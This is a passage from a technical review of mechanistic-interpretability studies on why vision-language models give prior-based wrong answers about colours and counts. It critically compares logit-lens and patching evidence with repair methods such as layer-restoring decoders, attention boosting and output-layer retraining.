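The model could default to the picture's colour even though Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found, using the logit lens, that the usual colour tends to lead first. It may start with a weak association between strawberries and "red" under both questions, which patching can't detect because it is the same in both runs. The usual colour could then lead early, be overtaken by the picture's colour, and regain the lead only if late heads add it back.

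Which answer seems to arrive first may also depend on the size of each answer's logit lead. Suppose "blue" leads by 8 logits after the "here" question, while "red" leads by only 2 after the "usually" question. The two runs therefore differ by 10 logits, so a patch needs an $R$ above 0.2 to change "red" to "blue" but above 0.8 to change "blue" to "red". The picture's answer would seem to arrive first even if both patches had the same $R$ at every layer.

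The usual colour plausibly leads by only a small margin, since models often get the "usually" question wrong. Small leads would also make those answers easier to change by removing heads. But they can't explain the whole difference, because $R$ itself also rises earlier when the copied vector comes from the "here" run.

A more serious problem is that comparing two questions about one picture mainly finds heads that respond to the question's wording. It misses heads that read the colour the same way under both questions. Lietzow and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison that kept the question fixed and changed the picture. Removing the promoting heads found this way changed 40.6% of "here" answers in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and only 1.4% of "usually" answers. In LLaVA-NeXT the figures were 32.1% and 3.8%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B showed the same reversal on a smaller scale.

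They argue that the picture is still the more robust source, because 40.6% is well below the 68–96% for "usually" answers in the main experiment. But that comparison involves different sets of heads, so the results support only the weaker conclusion that answers based on the picture also depend on particular heads but are harder to disrupt. In the two PaliGemma models, even the heads from the second comparison mattered more for "usually" answers.

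### Whether a middle-layer lead controls the answer

The late-layer suppression explanation assumes that the model would have answered correctly if the late layers had not suppressed the correct answer's early lead. *Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026) argues instead that this lead may have no effect on the answer.

The main test uses POPE, a set of yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" In this version, the absent objects it asks about are ones that often appear alongside the objects in the picture. Zhang took 200 errors from each of three models and used the logit lens to check whether the correct word was the most probable one in at least one layer of a chosen range. This was true of 68.5–91.0% of the errors. The ranges were wide, covering layers 12–24 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 10–21 of 28 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 6–26 of 28 in InternVL3-8B.

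Zhang divides the errors into three classes. In prior-override errors, the wrong answer matches the model's general tendency to say "yes" or "no". Errors that go against this tendency count as encoded but disconnected if the correct word led in a middle layer, and as perception failures if it didn't.

| Model | Assumed tendency | Correct word led in a middle layer | Prior-override | Encoded but disconnected | Perception failure |
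|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | "Yes" | 74.5% | 52 | 148 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | "No" | 91.0% | 158 | 18 | 24 |
| InternVL3-8B | "No" | 68.5% | 84 | 16 | 100 |

How an error is classified depends heavily on which answer the model is assumed to favour. When "yes" leads in the middle layers and the model then wrongly answers "no", the error is classed as "encoded but disconnected" in LLaVA but as "prior-override" in Qwen. The assumption is also doubtful, since most of the errors in LLaVA and InternVL3 go against it. LLaVA is assumed to favour "yes", but 148 of its 200 errors are wrong "no" answers.

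Zhang then copied vectors from correctly answered runs into incorrectly answered ones. Copying the running vector corrected 0 of 50 errors in LLaVA and 0 of 44 in Qwen. In InternVL3, the best combination of layer and position corrected 1 of 50. Zhang concludes that the correct answer is present in the middle layers but doesn't influence the final answer.

This test couldn't have detected such an influence because of how Zhang paired the runs. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" and the model says "no". Zhang always copied the vector from a run with a different correct answer, so that the vector couldn't simply bring in the right answer. With only two possible answers, that run must be one in which the model correctly said "no". Copying its vector therefore adds a signal for "no", so the model would still say "no" even if the vector completely controlled its answer.

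A correction under these conditions would have to come from another effect of the patch, such as disrupting whatever produced the wrong answer. That may explain the one exception, an attention head in layer 20 of InternVL3. Patching it corrected 13 of 50 errors, and 16 of 50 in a second sample. In the second sample, replacing the head's output with random noise corrected 7 errors and replacing it with zeros corrected 5, although neither replacement contains an answer.

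The samples are also small. Zero corrections in 50 attempts is compatible with a true correction rate of up to 7.1%, because $(1 - 0.071)^{50} \approx 0.025$. The corresponding limits are 8.0% for Qwen and 10.6% for InternVL3. A larger search over single heads in Qwen also found no effect, but it used the same kind of pairs.

Copying one position at a time is another weakness. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that replacing the signal at the answer position near the crossover hardly ever changed a colour answer, whereas replacing the signals at all positions changed 60–84% of answers to the usual colour. The second result is nearly guaranteed, because the remaining layers then do the same computation as for the ordinary picture. The replacements always came from an ordinary picture, so they also couldn't have pushed the model towards the altered colour.

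Replacing only the image tokens had at least 97% of the full effect in seven of the nine models, while replacing only the text tokens changed at most 2% of answers. So around the layer where "blue" first overtakes "yellow" at the answer position, the information that decides the answer is still mostly in the image tokens, where later layers can read it again.

Zhang's other results give a better reason to doubt the early lead, because the middle layers may just default to "yes". The paper reports that "yes" led in a middle layer in 95–100% of the wrong "no" answers, while "no" led in fewer than 5% of the wrong "yes" answers. In LLaVA, the correct word led in 74.5% of the errors, and wrong "no" answers make up 74% of them. A model whose middle layers favoured "yes" for every picture would produce about the same figure.

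This explanation fits the other two models less well, because their middle layers did not always favour "yes". The class counts imply that "no" led there in 18 of Qwen's 42 wrong "yes" answers and in 16 of InternVL3's 116.

Another experiment on LLaVA supports the default. Zhang added the word scores from layer 12 to the final ones, which corrected 128 of 149 wrong "no" answers but none of the 51 wrong "yes" answers. A constant bias towards "yes" would have the same effect. To test whether layer 12 contains more than this bias, one could check how often "yes" scores higher than "no" at that layer when the model correctly answers "no".

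Zhang's objection therefore holds in a weaker form. An answer's lead on the logit lens isn't evidence that the middle layers have any influence, although the patching test doesn't rule that influence out.

### Following or ignoring the picture on request

The evidence that models default to the picture comes mainly from experiments on colour. In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared colour with four other kinds of conflict (count, size, weight, and place or time). They told six models either "Consider only the image" or "Ignore the image", then compared the probabilities of the picture's answer and the answer expected from prior knowledge. Their test has 3,049 altered pictures, and its counting questions include the five-legged animals from VLMBias.

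On average, the models preferred the picture's answer 45.7% of the time when told to use the image, and the usual answer 68.9% of the time when told to ignore it. The second figure is weak evidence that they can ignore pictures, because only 14.7% of the examples were right under both instructions. With two possible answers, being right under just one instruction means preferring the same answer both times. The averages imply that this happened in about 85% of examples (45.7 + 68.9 − 2 × 14.7), so the instruction usually didn't change which answer the models preferred.

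The models' answers more often followed the picture for colour and size, but prior knowledge for counts, weight, and place or time. For counts, the models answered almost no examples correctly under both instructions. They may therefore default to the picture for colour but not for counts, as with the five-legged dog.

Image tokens seem to retain the extra leg. Li, Li and colleagues trained an image generator to redraw ordinary photographs from the final-layer vectors of the image tokens, then used it to redraw pictures of the altered animals. Two people found the altered number of legs in 93–98% of the redrawn pictures, although the three models tested answered almost no questions about these animals correctly.

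The generator had trained only on ordinary photographs, so it is unlikely to have added the fifth leg by itself. This is strong evidence that the encoder didn't lose the leg. But it doesn't show that the model had counted the legs or carried the number to the answer position, since a generator can draw each leg in its place without counting them.

Fine-tuning provides some evidence that models need more than a better choice between picture and prior to get counts right. The researchers trained the models to follow the two instructions, using only conflicts about place and time. The share of examples they answered correctly under both instructions rose from 14.7% to 52.7% on average and approached 80% for colour, but rose less for counts. If the models already had the correct count and only failed to choose it, the training should have helped counts about as much as colours. The models could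 also be failing to retrieve or add up the legs, though a stronger prior for counts might have the same effect.

Li, Li and colleagues did activation patching on the fine-tuned models because the original models too rarely followed both instructions. Patching attention outputs at the answer position traced the choice to a band of at most 12 middle and late layers. Fine-tuning may have created or moved this band, so its position is weak evidence of where the original models make the choice.

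They also learned a single direction $u$ from the fine-tuned models and used it to control the original ones. At the chosen layers, they replaced the part of the running vector along $u$ with a fixed value $c$:

$$\tilde{h} = h - (u^{\top}h)\,u + c\,u$$

One value of $c$ makes the model favour the picture, and another makes it favour the prior. With no instruction in the prompt, changing $c$ produced correct answers in both settings for 37.7% of examples, compared with 5.9% for a random direction. The original models therefore respond to a signal that selects between the two sources, even though written instructions rarely produce that signal.

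A model can select the picture as its source and still fail to find the relevant part of it. *Grounding on Request* (2026) trained models to use either the image or the text when given a word that stands for that source, then tested them on frames from news videos. The words gave strong control over the use of text, but the models often failed to change their answer when the visual evidence changed. Cropping the frame to the relevant region improved control over the use of the image, so part of the problem was finding the evidence.

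The closest experiment on internal components for counting uses a false number in the prompt. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision–Language Models*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues asked models to describe, for example, four waterlilies when the picture showed three. The models often corrected the false number when there were few objects, but accepted it more often as the number of objects grew. The researchers traced this behaviour to a small set of attention heads in three models. Those heads may not explain the five-legged dog case, where the prompt contains no false number.

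## Which repairs restore the correct answer

A repair can test an explanation of why a model answers incorrectly. If late layers override the correct answer, restoring an earlier layer's preference should help. If the middle layers fail to retrieve a detail, increasing attention to it should help. If the output layer misreads a count, retraining that layer should help. Researchers have tried all three repairs, but mostly on different models and questions.

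### Restoring an earlier layer's preference

Wang and colleagues, who traced the false objects in LLaVA's captions, turned that finding into a decoder called DeCo. A decoder is the procedure that picks words from a model's scores. For each word, DeCo lists the likely candidates in the final layer and finds the layer between 20 and 28 (of 32) where one of them reaches the highest probability. It then adds a share of that layer's logits to the final ones:

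$$z_{\text{new}} = z^{N} + \alpha \, p_{\max} \, z^{A}$$

Here $z^{N}$ are the final logits, $z^{A}$ are the chosen layer's logits, $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability in that layer, and $\alpha$ is a strength between 0.1 and 0.6. Suppose the final logit for "bird" is 1 higher than the logit for "umbrella", but in layer 24 "umbrella" was 4 higher and had a probability of 0.9. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, DeCo raises "umbrella" by 0.5 × 0.9 × 4 = 1.8 relative to "bird", which puts "umbrella" 0.8 ahead.

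DeCo lowered the share of captions mentioning a nonexistent object from 45.0% to 37.8% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 58.8% to 41.2% in InstructBLIP. A small part of such gains may come from mentioning fewer objects overall, since on another set of pictures the share of objects actually present that LLaVA's captions mentioned also fell, from 48.9% to 47.5%.

DeCo's benefit came mainly from layers 20–28. Using layers 1–16 or 29–32 had little effect. Late-layer suppression would produce this pattern, but there are other possible explanations. In early layers, the probability is usually spread over many words, so $p_{\max}$ is small and DeCo adds little. The last layers' logits resemble the final ones, so adding them rarely changes which word ranks highest.

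Li and colleagues designed a more selective decoder, CALRD (Conflict-Aware Layer Reference Decoding), which intervenes only when a leading word loses probability. It finds the layer just before the sharpest change in the word probabilities and takes the most probable word there. That word's probability is the confidence, $D$. The retention, $\rho$, is the word's final probability divided by $D$, with a maximum of 1. Together they determine how much weight the earlier layer receives:

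$$\lambda = D\,(1-\rho), \qquad z_{\text{new}} = (1-\lambda)\,z^{N} + \lambda\,z^{\text{earlier}}$$

Suppose the probability of "gray" falls from 0.8 to 0.1. The retention is 0.125, so the weight is 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.70, which equals the drop in probability, 0.8 − 0.1. If the logit for "gray" is 3 above that for "blonde" in the earlier layer and 2 below it at the end, the new difference is 0.3 × (−2) + 0.7 × 3 = +1.5, so "gray" ranks above "blonde" again.

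CALRD doesn't check whether an answer is correct, so it can also restore a wrong one. The Modal Dominance Ratio suggested that the picture's answer usually leads at first when the prompt contains a false sentence. When the picture shows blue bananas, however, the usual colour tends to lead at first. If "yellow" had a high probability just before "blue" overtook it, CALRD would push the model back towards the prior.

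Li and colleagues tested both decoders on questions with a false description. The questions in Conflict-VQA are open-ended, and those in PhD-icc are yes/no. The table shows accuracy without either decoder and the percentage-point change with each, when the model always picks the highest-scoring word.

| Model | Conflict-VQA | DeCo | CALRD | PhD-icc | DeCo | CALRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 39.6% | +1.7 | +4.5 | 41.1% | +1.0 | +8.5 |
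| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36.2% | +1.8 | +5.7 | 27.7% | +3.3 | +8.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 42.4% | +1.0 | +7.2 | 28.2% | +5.4 | +8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.6% | −1.8 | +4.5 | 51.3% | +0.4 | +4.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.6% | −0.3 | +1.8 | 60.3% | +1.9 | +3.4 |

Qwen3-VL-8B gained the least from CALRD. Li and colleagues suggest that stronger models have less to recover because they already resolve more conflicts correctly. But the false descriptions in Conflict-VQA lowered Qwen3-VL's score by 15.7 points, a slightly larger drop than any other model had, and CALRD recovered only about 12% of that loss. Most of the loss therefore has another cause, or takes a form that CALRD can't undo.

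LLaVA-1.5, by contrast, lost only 2.5 points of accuracy to the false descriptions but gained 5.7 from CALRD. With CALRD, the model was more accurate when the description was false (41.9%) than it had been with a true description and no repair (38.7%). CALRD must therefore correct some errors that the false descriptions didn't cause.

The yes/no gains are harder to interpret. In Zhang's experiment, adding middle-layer scores to LLaVA's final scores corrected most wrong "no" answers but no wrong "yes" answers. A decoder that restores middle-layer scores could likewise gain accuracy by offsetting a general preference for "no".

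These results don't show whether either decoder restores counts. Li and colleagues report only combined accuracy for all question types in Conflict-VQA, and DeCo's main tests concern whether objects are present. Both decoders may help little with counting. CALRD can restore a word only if that word ranked first in an earlier layer, and in Che and colleagues' experiments with dots, the correct number ranked first only in the last two layers, even when the model counted correctly.

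### Strengthening attention to the counted objects

Alzahrani and colleagues tried to repair counting by making some attention heads attend more to the counted part. They did this by adding $\log \alpha$ to the attention scores of its image tokens. If the part receives 5% of a head's attention and $\alpha$ is 3, its new share after rescaling is

$$\frac{3 \times 0.05}{3 \times 0.05 + 0.95} \approx 14\%$$

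They changed only the 5%, 7% or 10% of heads whose attention best picked out the marked region. In half of the settings, they also hid the rest of the picture from these heads. They tried two values of $\alpha$, for a total of 12 settings, and report each model's best result as an upper bound.

Accuracy on altered images rose by an average of 3.3 points across 14 open models, and the share of answers giving the usual count fell by 4.0 points. The accuracy gains ranged from 0.9 points in Gemma-4-31B (five of the 554 images) to 5.8 points in Qwen3-VL-8B (32 images). Choosing the best of 12 settings on the same images used to measure the gains inflates these figures, because the best setting would usually show a small gain even if the settings only changed answers at random.

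The researchers also marked the relevant region by hand, which gave the models help that an ordinary user couldn't give. Blurring the surroundings or warning the model about altered images helped slightly more than this repair did. The chosen heads could be in any layer, so the gain, like that from the VELens intervention, doesn't show that the middle layers caused the errors.

*Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues, 2025) compared repairs in early, middle and late layers. The researchers showed models pictures of up to 50 objects on patterned backgrounds, used a segmentation model to find the objects, and doubled the attention weights of the image tokens that covered them. The table shows how often the models gave the exact count.

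| Model | No change | Early layers boosted | Middle layers boosted | Late layers boosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 33% | 35% | 11% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19% | 20% | 19% | 19% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 32% | 29% | 24% | 30% |

Boosting attention in the middle layers of Qwen3-VL-8B severely reduced accuracy, which fell from 87% to 39% even on pictures with fewer than about ten objects. If weak attention in these layers had caused the errors, boosting it there should have helped most. Also halving the attention to the background made little difference to this pattern, with accuracies of 36%, 10% and 35% for the three groups of layers.

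In the Qwen models, the middle group has 16 layers and the early group only eight, so boosting the middle group was also a larger intervention. In Kimi-VL-A3B, each group has nine layers, and boosting the middle group still did the most harm. This fits the patching evidence that middle layers are important for transferring a count, but it doesn't support the idea that they would transfer it correctly if they attended more to the objects.

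The harm was less clear in photographs. Boosting the middle layers of Qwen3-VL left its accuracy unchanged at 22%, but accuracy fell to 12% when attention to the background was also halved. Nearly all the scores are consistent with a test of about 50 photographs, so a few answers could account for much of the difference.

Extra attention could harm counting by distorting the signal that carries the number. In the earlier example, a head gives each leg a weight of 1 and everything else a combined weight of 4, so four legs receive 50% of its attention and five receive 56%. Doubling the legs' weights raises these shares to 67% and 71%, which narrows the gap between them. Eight legs would normally receive 67%, so later layers might process four legs as if there were eight. Sengupta and colleagues report the size of the counting errors but not their direction, so their averages can't confirm this.

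A failed attention boost is therefore weak evidence against retrieval failure. The boost may bring in more information about the legs but corrupt the information about how many there are. Changing a few well-chosen heads, as Alzahrani and colleagues did, may avoid some of this damage.

### Retraining the output layer

The largest gains in counting come from a repair aimed at readout failure. Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, looked for where the count gets lost, then retrained only the part they considered faulty. Their pictures show one to nine squares, circles, triangles or stars in six colours on a black 9×9 grid, with each object in its own cell so that none overlap.

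Researchers trained linear probes on several parts of five models. One probe used the average of the encoder's vectors, and others used the last image token, the answer position, or averages over many tokens. The encoder's output contained enough information to recover the count. In LLaVA-OneVision, a probe at the answer position after the last layer was almost always right, while the model's own output layer was about 30 points less accurate with the same vector. The other four models behaved similarly.

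The probe's near-perfect accuracy may overstate how well the models represent number. Alghisi and colleagues reused the same object positions for all 24 combinations of shape and colour. They trained each probe on two thirds of the pictures and tested it on the rest. Unless they kept all pictures with the same arrangement on one side of that split, a test picture could have repeated a training arrangement in another colour. The probe might then have relied on the arrangement instead of a general representation of count.

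Retraining the output layer was a harder test because the training pictures used different objects and positions. The researchers froze the rest of the model and trained the output layer on 4,860 pictures of white shapes and coloured plus signs, then tested it on the original coloured shapes. They separately retrained it on 3,000 photographs and tested it on 480 others.

| Model | Shapes before | Shapes after | Photographs before | Photographs after |
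|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 52.3% | 73.5% | 67.1% | 70.5% |
| LLaVA-Interleave-7B | 45.7% | 66.6% | 46.3% | 51.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 67.5% | 81.1% | 46.1% | 49.7% |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 74.9% | 89.3% | 66.7% | 74.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 64.7% | 80.1% | 62.6% | 65.6% |

Accuracy on shapes rose by 13.6 to 21.2 points. This is strong evidence that the final vector contains information about the count that the original output layer doesn't use. The result is consistent with work by El-Shangiti and colleagues, who improved a model's counts by steering along a probe's direction.

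The average gain on photographs was only 4.5 points. Alghisi and colleagues attribute the difference to more complex scenes and uneven training data. Alternatively, the count may reach the answer position less often in photographs, and a new output layer can't use a count that never gets there. Their layer analysis covered only the plain shapes, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

Other objects can cause errors that the layer analysis didn't cover. When the researchers asked about magenta circles and added large red circles to the picture, accuracy fell by an average of 23 points across seven models. Small red stars, which are easier to tell apart from the targets, lowered it by 14 points. The model must select the right objects before it can count them, and retraining the output layer can't recover information about objects that earlier layers failed to separate.

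Some counting biases also remained after the retraining. When the prompt listed the possible answers, models still did better on nine objects than on six, seven or eight. Alghisi and colleagues conclude that the output layer isn't the source of such biases.

The gain on shapes doesn't rule out late-layer suppression either. The last layers might push the running vector towards "four" but leave the evidence for "five" intact in another direction. A retrained output layer could then learn to ignore the push and use that evidence, restoring the correct answer even though the original output layer had worked normally until the last layers added the push.

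### Why a successful repair can support the wrong diagnosis

A repair that strengthens the evidence for the correct answer can outweigh a prior whether the fault is in the middle layers or the last ones. For example, two models might both say that a five-legged dog has four legs. In the first, evidence worth 3 logits puts "five" ahead until the last layers add 5 logits to "four". In the second, "four" starts 3 logits ahead, and the middle layers retrieve evidence for "five" worth only 2 logits, so "five" never leads.

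| | Final lead of "five" | With the evidence doubled | With the push towards "four" removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence, suppressed late | 3 − 5 = −2 | 6 − 5 = +1 | +3 |
| Weak evidence, never ahead | 2 − 3 = −1 | 4 − 3 = +1 | +2 |

Both repairs restore the correct answer in both models. The second kind of repair fails only when almost no evidence arrives, because removing the push then leaves "five" and "four" about equally probable.

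Success with CALRD is somewhat more specific evidence, since the correct word must have led in an earlier layer. But the model may have favoured that word by default, whatever the image showed, as with "yellow" for the yellow banana that the text calls brown. Researchers could check by recording the earlier layer's scores in a run with a plain grey image and restoring those instead. If that restored "yellow" just as often, the decoder would be restoring a guess rather than information from the image.

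The size of the gain also matters, because a repair that corrects only a few errors provides little evidence about the rest. The table divides each gain by the error rate before the repair.

| Repair | Test | Gain in accuracy | Net share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALRD, Qwen3-VL-8B | Open questions with a false description | 1.8 points | 8% |
| CALRD, LLaVA-1.6-7B | Open questions with a false description | 7.2 points | 12% |
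| Stronger attention, average of 14 models | Altered counts | 3.3 points | About 7% |
| New output layer, average of 5 models | Counts of plain shapes | 17.1 points | 44% |
| New output layer, average of 5 models | Counts in photographs | 4.5 points | 11% |

The tests differ too much to rank the repairs. The table gives net figures, so a repair could have corrected more errors than shown while making some correct answers wrong. Apart from the new output layer on plain shapes, every repair left nearly nine tenths or more of the errors. The remaining errors might have a different cause, or the repairs might have been too weak or poorly targeted.

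Checking the intermediate step would make both successful and failed repairs more informative. After strengthening attention to a fifth leg, researchers could use a probe to test whether the count had become easier to read at the answer position. If it had but the model still answered "four", the remaining fault would be later in the model. If it hadn't, the repair would not have had its intended effect, and the wrong answer would be little evidence of the cause.

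### Both repairs on colours and counts

None of these five studies applies both a late-layer repair and an attention repair to colour and count errors in the same model. Doing so would directly test whether models fail in different ways on salient features and on counts. Researchers could use pictures of blue bananas and five-legged dogs, keeping only those for which the model gives the usual colour or number of legs. For each picture, they would separately restore an earlier layer's ranking of the answers and strengthen attention to the relevant region in the middle layers alone.

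The useful measure is how much the advantage of one repair over the other changes between colours and counts. If $g$ is the share of errors that a repair corrects,

$$I = (g_{\text{restore}}^{\text{colour}} - g_{\text{attend}}^{\text{colour}}) - (g_{\text{restore}}^{\text{count}} - g_{\text{attend}}^{\text{count}})$$

Suppose restoring an earlier layer corrects 40% of colour errors and 10% of count errors, while stronger attention corrects 15% and 35%. Then $I$ is 25 − (−25), or 50 points, as the proposed division predicts. If restoring the layer instead corrects 40% of colour errors and 20% of count errors, and stronger attention corrects 30% and 10%, $I$ is zero. Both methods would then correct colour errors more often than count errors, but $I$ would give no evidence that the two types of error have different mechanisms.

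The gap between the wrong answer's score and the correct answer's score should be similar for the colour and count errors, since almost any change can reverse a small gap. Researchers should choose the strength of each repair on pictures that are not in the test. The test should also include ordinary bananas and dogs, because otherwise a repair that makes every unusual answer more likely would look successful.

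The experiment should also ask about the colour of a shirt button and whether a field holds one cow or a herd, to separate the effect of question type from the effect of how widely the information is spread. If stronger attention helps with the button and restoring an earlier layer helps with the herd, the spread of the information matters more than whether the question asks for a colour or a number.

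Counts also need a third repair, a new output layer trained on other pictures. If the new layer corrected many of the count errors that the other two repairs left, the correct count must often have reached the final vector. Middle-layer retrieval failure would then be unlikely to explain those errors, even if stronger attention had corrected others.
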